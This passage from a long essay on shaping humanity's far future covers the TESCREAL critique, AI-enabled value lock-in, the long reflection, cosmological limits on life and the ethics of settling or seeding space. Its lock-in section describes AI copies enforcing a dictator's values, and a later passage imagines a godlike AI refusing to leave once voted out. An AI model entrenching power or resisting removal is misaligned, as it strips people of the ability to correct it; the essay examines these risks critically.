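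These are real differences, but free choices can still add up to something that nobody wanted. In South Korea in 1990, about 116 boys were born for every 100 girls (about 105 is normal), because many couples used ultrasound and abortion to avoid having daughters. The government had already forbidden doctors to reveal a fetus's sex. By the late 2000s the ratio was close to normal again, largely because couples had stopped preferring sons. Each new set of parents could make their own choice. The country could not have recovered in this way if earlier parents had also been able to give their sons a permanent preference for sons.

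### The TESCREAL critique

The AI ethicist Timnit Gebru and Torres argue that eugenics is still shaping the future through the technology industry. In a 2024 paper, they coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Rationalism here means a movement to improve reasoning, effective altruism is a movement to do good on the basis of evidence, and longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter enormously. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, traces the values behind the race for artificial general intelligence to Anglo-American eugenics and says that racism, ableism and other old prejudices remain widespread among the people running that race.

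Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), a summary of Gebru and Torres's paper, describes two waves of eugenics. The first tried to control who had children, and the second began in the 1990s, when biotechnology seemed to make it possible to improve people within a single generation. Gebru and Torres think the seven TESCREAL movements belong to the second wave. They point to the movements' shared ancestry, overlapping membership, hopes of utopia mixed with fears of apocalypse, and preoccupation with IQ.

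This history is right about Julian Huxley, who promoted both eugenics and transhumanism, but it is weaker as an account of all seven movements. The acronym refers to modern cosmism, and the older Russian tradition began with Fedorov, who wanted to end natural selection rather than improve on it. A movement's origins also prove little about what its members believe now. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also introduced the statistical idea of correlation, and using it does not make a cancer researcher a eugenicist. Gebru and Torres do offer evidence of continuity, including offensive statements by leading figures, but this is evidence about those figures rather than everyone in the seven movements.

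Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, grants that the label helps outsiders notice shared assumptions. Both the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and Andreessen assume that AI will largely determine the future, though Yudkowsky wants to halt AI research because he expects it to kill everyone, and Andreessen thinks that delay will lead to deaths. A medieval peasant would see a similar likeness between Republicans and Democrats, who all believe in elections. Brennan complains that Torres treats people who hold one of these beliefs as if they held them all. This complaint is fairer to some of Torres's articles than to the paper. Globaia's guide to the paper states that not everyone associated with these ideologies holds every view in it. In October 2026 Torres called TESCREAL just a name for Silicon Valley's dominant worldview. That is easier to defend, but a worldview that includes both Yudkowsky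 and Andreessen gives little guidance on what should happen next.

The paper's best criticisms do not depend on eugenics. One is that nobody can write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test a bridge because they know what it has to carry. Jaiswal also reports that a small number of current and former billionaires have put tens of billions of dollars into these movements. Lewis's worry about a few planners deciding for billions of people applies to these funders whatever earlier thinkers in their movements believed.

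### How values could become permanent

Past planners did not keep control for long. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted twelve years. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that advanced AI could remove the usual causes of such failures. *Value lock-in*, as they define it, happens when the range of values that powerful actors might eventually hold shrinks sharply and is very unlikely to widen again. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a person, and their argument has three stages:

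1. *Preserving the values.* A constitution leaves later judges to guess what its authors would have thought about new cases. A stored artificial mind that had discussed the constitution with its authors at length could answer questions about such cases.
2. *Carrying them out.* AI officials and soldiers would replace human ones, who have aims of their own. If any official's values seemed to drift, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind and ask for its judgement.
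3. *Preventing interference.* An institution that already dominated the world could watch for rivals, stop them from arming, and keep copies of itself in many places.

Copying errors would be a small problem. Suppose that each copy of a file has an independent 1 per cent chance of getting a particular digit wrong. If the institution keeps three copies and goes by the majority, the chance of error falls to

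3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ ≈ 0.0003,

and with five copies it is about one in 100,000. However, if the founders wrote down a cruel rule, every copy will contain it, and this method will preserve the cruelty as accurately as anything else.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that such institutions could last for millions of years and plausibly trillions. They claim only that this is feasible, and they are less sure about the second stage than about the others, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI exactly the intended values. But even a small yearly risk of permanent lock-in adds up over time. If it were one in a thousand every year, the total risk would be 63 per cent over a thousand years and over 99 per cent over five thousand, though precautions could lower the yearly risk.

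The philosopher William MacAskill adds other routes, including immortality, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025). He imagines Stalin training an AI to imitate him closely and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. The copies would matter more than the absence of ageing. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which abolishing ageing would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years. Rivals remove most dictators before they die of old age, but a dictator's copies might not remove him.

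Another route, which Lewis feared, is for rulers to choose the preferences of the next generation. They would not need informers or prisons, because nobody would want to rebel. MacAskill points out that this could happen without a dictator. Parents who sincerely believed in the morality of their day might build it into their children, and so end the disagreements between generations that have helped morality to improve. An opinion poll in such a society would show overwhelming support for its values, but that support would not be evidence that the values were good.

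### Keeping the future open

People could avoid some of this by waiting. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have proposed a *long reflection*, a period in which humanity first makes itself safe from catastrophe and then debates what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. About 60 million people die each year, so a reflection that delayed a cure for ageing would allow a great many deaths that the cure could have prevented. But people could keep curing diseases while putting off decisions such as who owns other galaxies.

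MacAskill's recent work makes the idea more general. In *Beyond existential risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue against Bostrom's principle that reducing existential risk should be the overwhelming focus for people trying to improve humanity's long-term prospects. They think the principle treats most futures as either nearly worthless or nearly ideal, when survivors could also lock in values and institutions that lead to a mediocre future. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill proposes what he considers a better aim, a society on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He calls this society "viatopia" and compares it to a teenager who does not know what she wants to do and gets a good education in the meantime. It would be rich and peaceful, keep many futures possible, and encourage people to examine their values.

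MacAskill's proposal is wiser than aiming at a fixed utopia, but it still requires judgements about value, because he wants better arguments to win over time and people disagree about which arguments are better. He also wants the arrangements to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. That would lock in a procedure, which is safer than locking in its results only if the procedure lets people correct it.

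Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, also by MacAskill, proposes more practical measures. Governments could restrict claims to resources in space and slow the most rapid AI development. They could also give new laws and institutions an expiry date, after which people would have to approve them again. Intelsat, the international satellite network, began under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join.

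Thomas Jefferson wanted every constitution to lapse after 19 years because he had calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any time would be dead by then. James Madison replied that the dead leave improvements as well as laws, and that people who enjoy the improvements owe something in return. Jefferson's calculation would also fail if people stopped dying, since the original majority would never be replaced. MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after a certain amount of computation, which would make sense if fast artificial minds could have centuries of experience in a year.

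### Power to prevent and power to impose

All of these remedies need protection from people who don't want to wait. If one country designs obedient citizens or sends out probes to claim the nearest stars during the long reflection, the others can no longer decide much of what they were reflecting on, so someone has to be able to stop it. But a power that can stop harmful competition everywhere may also be able to impose bad values everywhere, and nobody outside it could then correct the mistake. A singleton is the clearest case, though an alliance that no one can resist would have the same advantage.

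Hanson raises a version of this problem in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*. He notes that MacAskill, who fears lock-in, wants enough central power to halt change for a while and limit competition between values. Hanson is less worried about lock-in because he expects any power that dominated the Earth to meet alien competitors in roughly a billion years. But that is 200,000 times as long as people have had writing, so the prospect would offer little comfort to people living under that power.

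MacAskill acknowledged in 2025 that plans for a single leader in AI raise the risk of autocracy. He prefers to divide power among several companies, a coalition of democracies or the members of a global project. He would also have armies buy AI from more than one supplier, and require the systems to refuse to help with a coup.

A more thoroughgoing answer is to let many communities live by different values. Suppose that there are ten, and each has an independent 10 per cent chance of locking in something terrible. The chance that all ten do so is one in ten billion, but the chance that at least one does is

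1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

Plural arrangements therefore protect humanity as a whole much better than they protect each person in it. A right to leave would help people whose communities turn out badly, but not if their rulers had designed them never to want to leave. Preventing that would require a rule for all communities and some power to enforce it. This power could be much narrower than a world government's, just as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft without deciding where people should fly. It would still carry some risk, because inspectors who can enter every laboratory could exceed their orders.

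Some people hope to escape the dilemma by giving the power to a machine that is better than any of us. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) complained that even the optimistic plans she had heard in San Francisco leave people little control over their future. An employee of a large AI laboratory told her that he saw no alternative to rule by an AI god, which he hoped would be benevolent. He would have preferred another outcome, but thought this one much better than everyone dying. Teslo asks what democracy would mean in such a world, and when most of humanity would have agreed to it. Her evidence comes largely from conversations over three weeks, so it cannot show how common these views are, but her question about consent still applies if they are rare.

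Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's once people had determined "to our own satisfaction" that it was fully aligned. Only people alive at the time, and probably only a few of them, would make that judgment, but their descendants would have to live with it. Later generations would still govern themselves if they could vote the AI out and it would leave. If it stayed because it knew better, the generation that appointed it would have decided for all the others, even if the AI was right.

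## How far intelligence could spread and what a mistake would cost

A permanent decision affects more lives the longer intelligence survives and the farther it spreads. Advocates of directing evolution often call the future of intelligence cosmic, and in Kurzweil's last epoch, intelligence saturates the universe. Physics allows a future far larger than one planet, but probably not an endless one, and most of the visible universe is out of reach.

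### Unending thought on finite energy

In *Time without end* (1979), the physicist Freeman Dyson worked out how life might continue for ever in a universe that keeps expanding and cooling. He assumed that consciousness depends on how a brain is organised rather than on what it is made of, so life could move into whatever bodies suited the cold. He also assumed a scaling law, under which an exact copy of a creature, adapted to half the temperature, would have the same experiences at half the speed.

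Under this law, a creature at temperature *T* thinks at a rate proportional to *T* but uses energy at a rate proportional to *T*². Halving the temperature therefore halves the energy each thought uses. If the energy per thought keeps falling fast enough, an endless series of thoughts can use a finite amount of energy, just as the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on never exceeds 1.

Waste heat is an obstacle. The most heat a creature can radiate away is proportional to *T*³, which falls faster than the heat it produces, so below a certain temperature it could not cool itself. Dyson's solution was hibernation. Life would be awake for a shrinking fraction of the time, proportional to *T*, and would go on radiating heat while it slept. Its average rate of thought would then be proportional to *T*² and its energy use to *T*³. In Dyson's example the temperature falls with time *t* as *t*^(−3/8). Counting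 from *t* = 1, the total amount of thought grows in proportion to

∫ *t*^(−3/4) d*t* = 4(*t*^(1/4) − 1),

which has no limit, while the total energy is proportional to

∫ *t*^(−9/8) d*t* = 8(1 − *t*^(−1/8)),

which never exceeds 8. Dyson estimated that a society as complex as present-day humanity could live for ever on the energy the Sun gives off in eight hours. It would have to be patient, since late in its history doubling its total experience would take fifteen times as long as it had already lived.

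In 1998 two teams of astronomers reported that the expansion of the universe is speeding up. The simplest explanation is a cosmological constant, a form of dark energy that does not thin out as space expands. Krauss and Starkman point out in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* that such a universe contains faint radiation at a constant temperature. Life could stay colder than this only by running a refrigerator, which uses energy. Each thought would therefore need some minimum amount of energy, so a finite store of energy would allow only a finite number of thoughts.

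Krauss and Starkman also argue that Dyson's plan would fail in any expanding universe. The sleepers need an alarm clock, which would eventually break with nobody awake to mend it. A finite system also has a limited number of states, so it must eventually stop or repeat itself. Dyson replied in *Is Life Analog or Digital?* (2001) that this last argument holds for digital life but not for analogue life. He imagined a living cloud of dust grains that spreads out as it cools and so gains new states.

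Dyson's reply depends on a cloud that can grow without limit. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates that if dark energy is constant, nothing that drifts more than about 17.3 billion light years away can ever return, even at the speed of light. A cloud could not hold together beyond that size, so the reply seems to fail in the kind of universe most cosmologists think we live in.

Freese and Kinney, in *The Ultimate Fate of Life in an Accelerating Universe*, find that if dark energy weakens in certain ways, the background radiation cools fast enough for life to continue indefinitely. They add that life could store only a finite number of memories, so it might be immortal even though no individual was. In 2025 the DESI survey of galaxies reported hints that dark energy is weakening, but the evidence was not strong enough to count as a discovery. Even if life can't continue indefinitely,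 the limit is very remote, since Krauss and Starkman think the available energy could support creatures with metabolisms like ours for more than 10⁵⁰ years.

### Tipler's collapse and the making of universes

In *The Physics of Immortality* (1994), the physicist Frank Tipler argued that life could think infinitely many thoughts in a finite time, but only if the universe stopped expanding and collapsed. Life would think faster and faster as the end approached. The final state would have enough computing power to resurrect everyone who had ever lived, as simulations. Tipler called this state the Omega Point, after Teilhard, and identified it with God.

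Dyson had already considered a collapsing universe and concluded that life there had "no escape from frying", because the background radiation would grow hotter without limit. Tipler proposed that life could survive by steering the collapse so that space contracted faster in some directions than in others, and drawing power from the resulting temperature differences. But as *The Beginning and the End* notes, his theory assumes that the universe will collapse, while the observed acceleration of its expansion suggests that it won't. Tipler later suggested that life could cancel the acceleration by annihilating ordinary matter, which no experiment has shown to be possible. His theory now depends on life causing the collapse that it originally assumed.

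Other writers hope that life could escape into a new universe. The physicist Lee Smolin proposed in the 1990s that every black hole produces one, with slightly different physical constants, so universes with many black holes leave the most descendants. In 1995 the cosmologist Edward Harrison proposed that intelligent beings make universes that suit beings like themselves. In Vidal's version, *cosmological artificial selection*, a civilisation simulates many possible universes and then chooses one to make. *Life, the Universe, and almost Everything* (2009) asks whether this could help life outlast a universe whose future otherwise looks deadly.

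Only a small part of this is established physics. Edward Farhi, Alan Guth and others calculated between 1987 and 1990 that a tiny, extremely dense region might expand into a separate universe, but this would require an unobserved quantum process and densities that nobody knows how to reach. It is conjecture that black holes produce new universes, that these universes inherit physical constants, and that anyone could choose those constants. Krauss and Starkman call the idea of baby universes "vastly more speculative" than the rest of their subject.

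Making a universe would also be a poor way to direct evolution. In the standard calculations, the new universe pinches off from the old one and looks like a black hole from outside. Its makers could not visit, send help or find out what had happened, so if they had created a universe full of misery, they could never correct the mistake.

### What is still within reach

The expansion of space limits how far anyone can go. Ord calls the region we could still influence the *affectable universe*. It has a radius of 16.5 billion light years and contains about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5 per cent of those in the observable universe. Astronomers can in principle see as far as 46.4 billion light years, but they see distant galaxies as they were long ago, and light sent from Earth today would never reach most of them.

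The number of galaxies a spacecraft could reach depends heavily on its speed. If it kept up a tenth of the speed of light, it could go a tenth as far as light and reach a thousandth of the volume, which contains about 20 million galaxies.

The affectable universe is also shrinking. Its radius, measured on a map that expands along with space, falls by about one light year each year, or one part in 16.5 billion. Since volume depends on the cube of the radius, the volume falls three times as fast:

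3 / 16,500,000,000 ≈ 1 / 5,500,000,000.

Ord rounds this to one part in 5 billion, which is about three galaxies a year. He gives these losses for longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---:|
| 1 million years | 1 in 5,000 |
| 10 million years | 1 in 500 |
| 100 million years | 1 in 50 |
| 1 billion years | 1 in 5 |
| 10 billion years | 4 in 5 |
| 150 billion years | nearly all |

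After about 150 billion years, only the 55 or so galaxies of our Local Group, which gravity holds together, would remain within reach. Each year of delay would lose three galaxies, but Ord argues in *The Precipice* (2020) that the loss should be judged relative to the total. A year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved the speed of the spacecraft, the chance of success or the quality of what people did with each galaxy by even one part in 5 billion.

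Distance limits how far away settlers could get help from Earth, as well as how far they could travel. Suppose settlers travel at nearly the speed of light, discover a flaw in their plans and ask Earth for advice. The voyage, the question and the answer each have to cross the same expanding distance, so the settlers can receive an answer only if they are at most a third of the way to the edge of the affectable universe. A sphere of that radius holds a twenty-seventh of the affectable universe, or about 740 million galaxies. The makers of a plan to fill the whole affectable universe therefore could not supervise it, and would have to give distant settlers the power to revise it themselves.

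### Why Bostrom puts safety before speed

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated how many lives humanity loses by settling space later rather than sooner. He considered only the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxy clusters around our own, which he took to have about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10 billion people, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. A century of delay would mean losing about that many lives, or more than 10 trillion a second.

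His other estimate assumes minds that run on computers. If the resources around one star could support 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain needs 10¹⁷, the supercluster could run

10¹³ × 10⁴² / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

minds at once. A century's delay would then cost 10³⁸ lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

These figures seem to make faster technology more important than almost anything else, but Bostrom concluded that people who want to maximise total well-being should put safety first. A delay loses only a small part of a very long future, whereas extinction loses all of it. Suppose the usable future lasts a billion years and produces the same value, *v*, every year. Raising the chance of survival by one percentage point then adds

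0.01 × 1,000,000,000 × *v* = 10,000,000 × *v*,

which is as much as ten million years of that future. If survival was already nearly certain, people could accept a delay of ten million years in exchange for the extra percentage point and break even. If they had only an even chance of surviving, a delay would cost half as much on average, because they might not have lived to use the time, and they could accept nearly twenty million years.

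This is a measure of how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth, not a recommendation to wait, because waiting has its own dangers. If the risk of extinction before settlement is one in 10,000 every year, waiting a century adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels the reduction the delay was supposed to achieve. The argument favours delay only when people use the time to become safer, for instance by testing a technology before they release it.

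Treating the value as constant is a simplification, because reachable resources shrink as galaxies recede. At Ord's rate, however, losing 1 per cent of them takes 50 million years, which strengthens the case for patience. Computers may also do more with the same energy in a colder universe, though Ord notes that other researchers dispute how much waiting would gain. Bostrom's estimates also assume that nobody else has already settled the supercluster.

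A more controversial assumption is that adding good lives makes the world better. Many people think we should make existing people happy but have no duty to create happy people. On that view, extinction is bad mainly for those who die, and reducing its risk by one percentage point prevents 83 million expected deaths. If a new technology would prevent nearly all deaths, delaying it by a year would lead to about 60 million deaths, so the reduction in risk would justify a delay of only about seventeen months. Bostrom accepts that someone who cares mainly about existing people must balance safety against speed, because those people need the technology before they die.

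The estimates also assume that the future will be good on balance. Bostrom considers this a modest assumption, because most people think present lives are worth living and an advanced civilisation could make later lives at least as good. But a civilisation that can provide good lives may not do so. People could afford to treat farm animals better, yet they slaughter more than 80 billion land animals a year, many of them after lives in crowded sheds. If *v* is negative, then by the same arithmetic, raising the chance of survival by one percentage point does as much harm as ten million years of delay would prevent.

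According to an entry on the EA Forum, a website for effective altruists, writers now often use Bostrom's title, "Astronomical Waste", to mean the loss from failed or flawed expansion instead of the loss from delay. A flawed expansion could be worse than waste if it filled the galaxies with suffering.

### War between worlds

Torres argued in a 2018 article that expansion would probably lead to this. Settlers on different worlds would evolve into different species, with different values and weapons. They would be too far apart to understand or police one another, so each would have reason to strike first. Torres concluded that every second of delay is desirable, whereas Bostrom had counted delay as an opportunity cost.

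Distance could also make war less likely. Two civilisations a thousand light years apart have little to gain from each other's land, and an invasion would be enormously expensive. But a weapon costs less than an army, and a fast one would give little warning. A missile launched from ten light years away at 99 per cent of the speed of light would arrive about five weeks after the light from its launch. Whether such a war is likely depends on how well worlds can defend themselves, which also affects how colonisers compete. Nobody knows enough about the weapons to be confident either way. Torres is therefore right to deny that spreading out must make humanity safer, but has not shown that war would be constant.

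The political scientist Daniel Deudney has a stronger case about the near future, because it involves technology that people already understand. In *Dark Skies* (2020) he argues that going into space has already increased the danger of nuclear war, since long-range missiles travel through space. He expects colonies within the solar system to add other dangers, including the use of asteroids as weapons, since a spacecraft that can deflect an asteroid from the Earth can also push one towards it.

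Asteroids as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hit the Earth about once in 100 million years, so the natural risk is roughly one in a million per century. The power to steer such asteroids would do more harm than good if the risk of someone aiming one at the Earth were higher than that. Keeping the risk of misuse that low century after century would be hard for any government. However, states could search for dangerous asteroids together and build the means to deflect one only after finding it. Deudney would keep satellites that monitor the climate and arms agreements but give up large-scale space settlement.

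Never settling space also has a downside, because the Sun will probably make the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. This is a reason to settle space eventually, but not to hurry. By Ord's figures, a society that spent a million years learning to live in peace before it left would lose only one in 5,000 of the galaxies it could have reached.

### Should people seed lifeless planets?

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to other planets so that life can evolve there. It would not require human settlers or intelligent machines. Francis Crick, who helped discover the structure of DNA, and the chemist Leslie Orgel suggested in 1973 that an alien civilisation might have started life on Earth this way. The chemist Michael Mautner wants humans to start life on other planets by the same method. In 1979, he and the engineer Gregory Matloff proposed using light sails to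 carry capsules of microbes to nearby solar systems.

Mautner thinks that people have a duty to protect and spread life because they belong to a single family of organisms that works to preserve and reproduce itself. This argument derives a duty from what organisms tend to do, so it has the same gap as the argument from an evolutionary trend. Mautner could instead start from the belief that life is valuable in itself. Many people share that belief and would think it a tragedy if the only living planet died and left the universe sterile.

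The philosopher Gary O'Brien objects in *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World-Creation* that animals might evolve from microbes sent to other planets and suffer on an enormous scale. Most wild animals have far more young than can survive. If a cod lays five million eggs in her life and, in a stable population, two of the young become adults, then about 2.5 million die early for each one that grows up, many by starving or being eaten. Even if each early death were only a hundred-thousandth as bad as an adult's life was good, the deaths would outweigh that life by 25 to 1.

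The calculation depends on whether the young can feel anything. Many die as eggs, and a newly hatched larva may have no experiences. If only the adults count, their lives might be good on balance, since an animal that dies badly may still have enjoyed food, warmth and play. So O'Brien's objection does not prove that a living planet would be worse than a barren one, though it does show that anyone who sends microbes imposes a risk of suffering on animals that cannot consent to it.

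Mautner's supporters might answer that intelligent beings could evolve on the new planets and relieve the suffering. On Earth, animals lived for more than half a billion years before humans appeared, and humans have done very little for wild ones since. If intelligence also requires several unlikely steps, as Carter believed, most planets with animals would never produce anyone able to help.

They might also object that if wild animals' lives are as bad as O'Brien argues, people ought to sterilise the Earth. But that would kill existing animals that may want to go on living, while leaving a barren planet alone takes nothing from anyone. Tsiolkovsky ignored this difference when he proposed to eliminate imperfect creatures for the sake of happier ones. His dislike of letting life evolve through millions of years of pain is much easier to accept as a reason not to start life than as a reason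 to kill creatures that already exist.

Someone who values life of any kind could try to avoid creating suffering by seeding planets that will stay habitable for only a billion years or so. On Earth, animals took about three billion years to evolve from the first microbes, so the seeded planets would probably have living things but nothing that suffers. However, evolution might go faster elsewhere, and this plan would give up the hope of starting new intelligent life.

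Directed panspermia also fails two of the tests of intentional evolution. The people sending the microbes would have a clear purpose, but they could not foresee what would evolve or recall the microbes once they had spread. They would lose very little by waiting. If the Earth has a billion habitable years left, spending 10,000 of them finding out which animals can suffer would use one part in 100,000 of that time.
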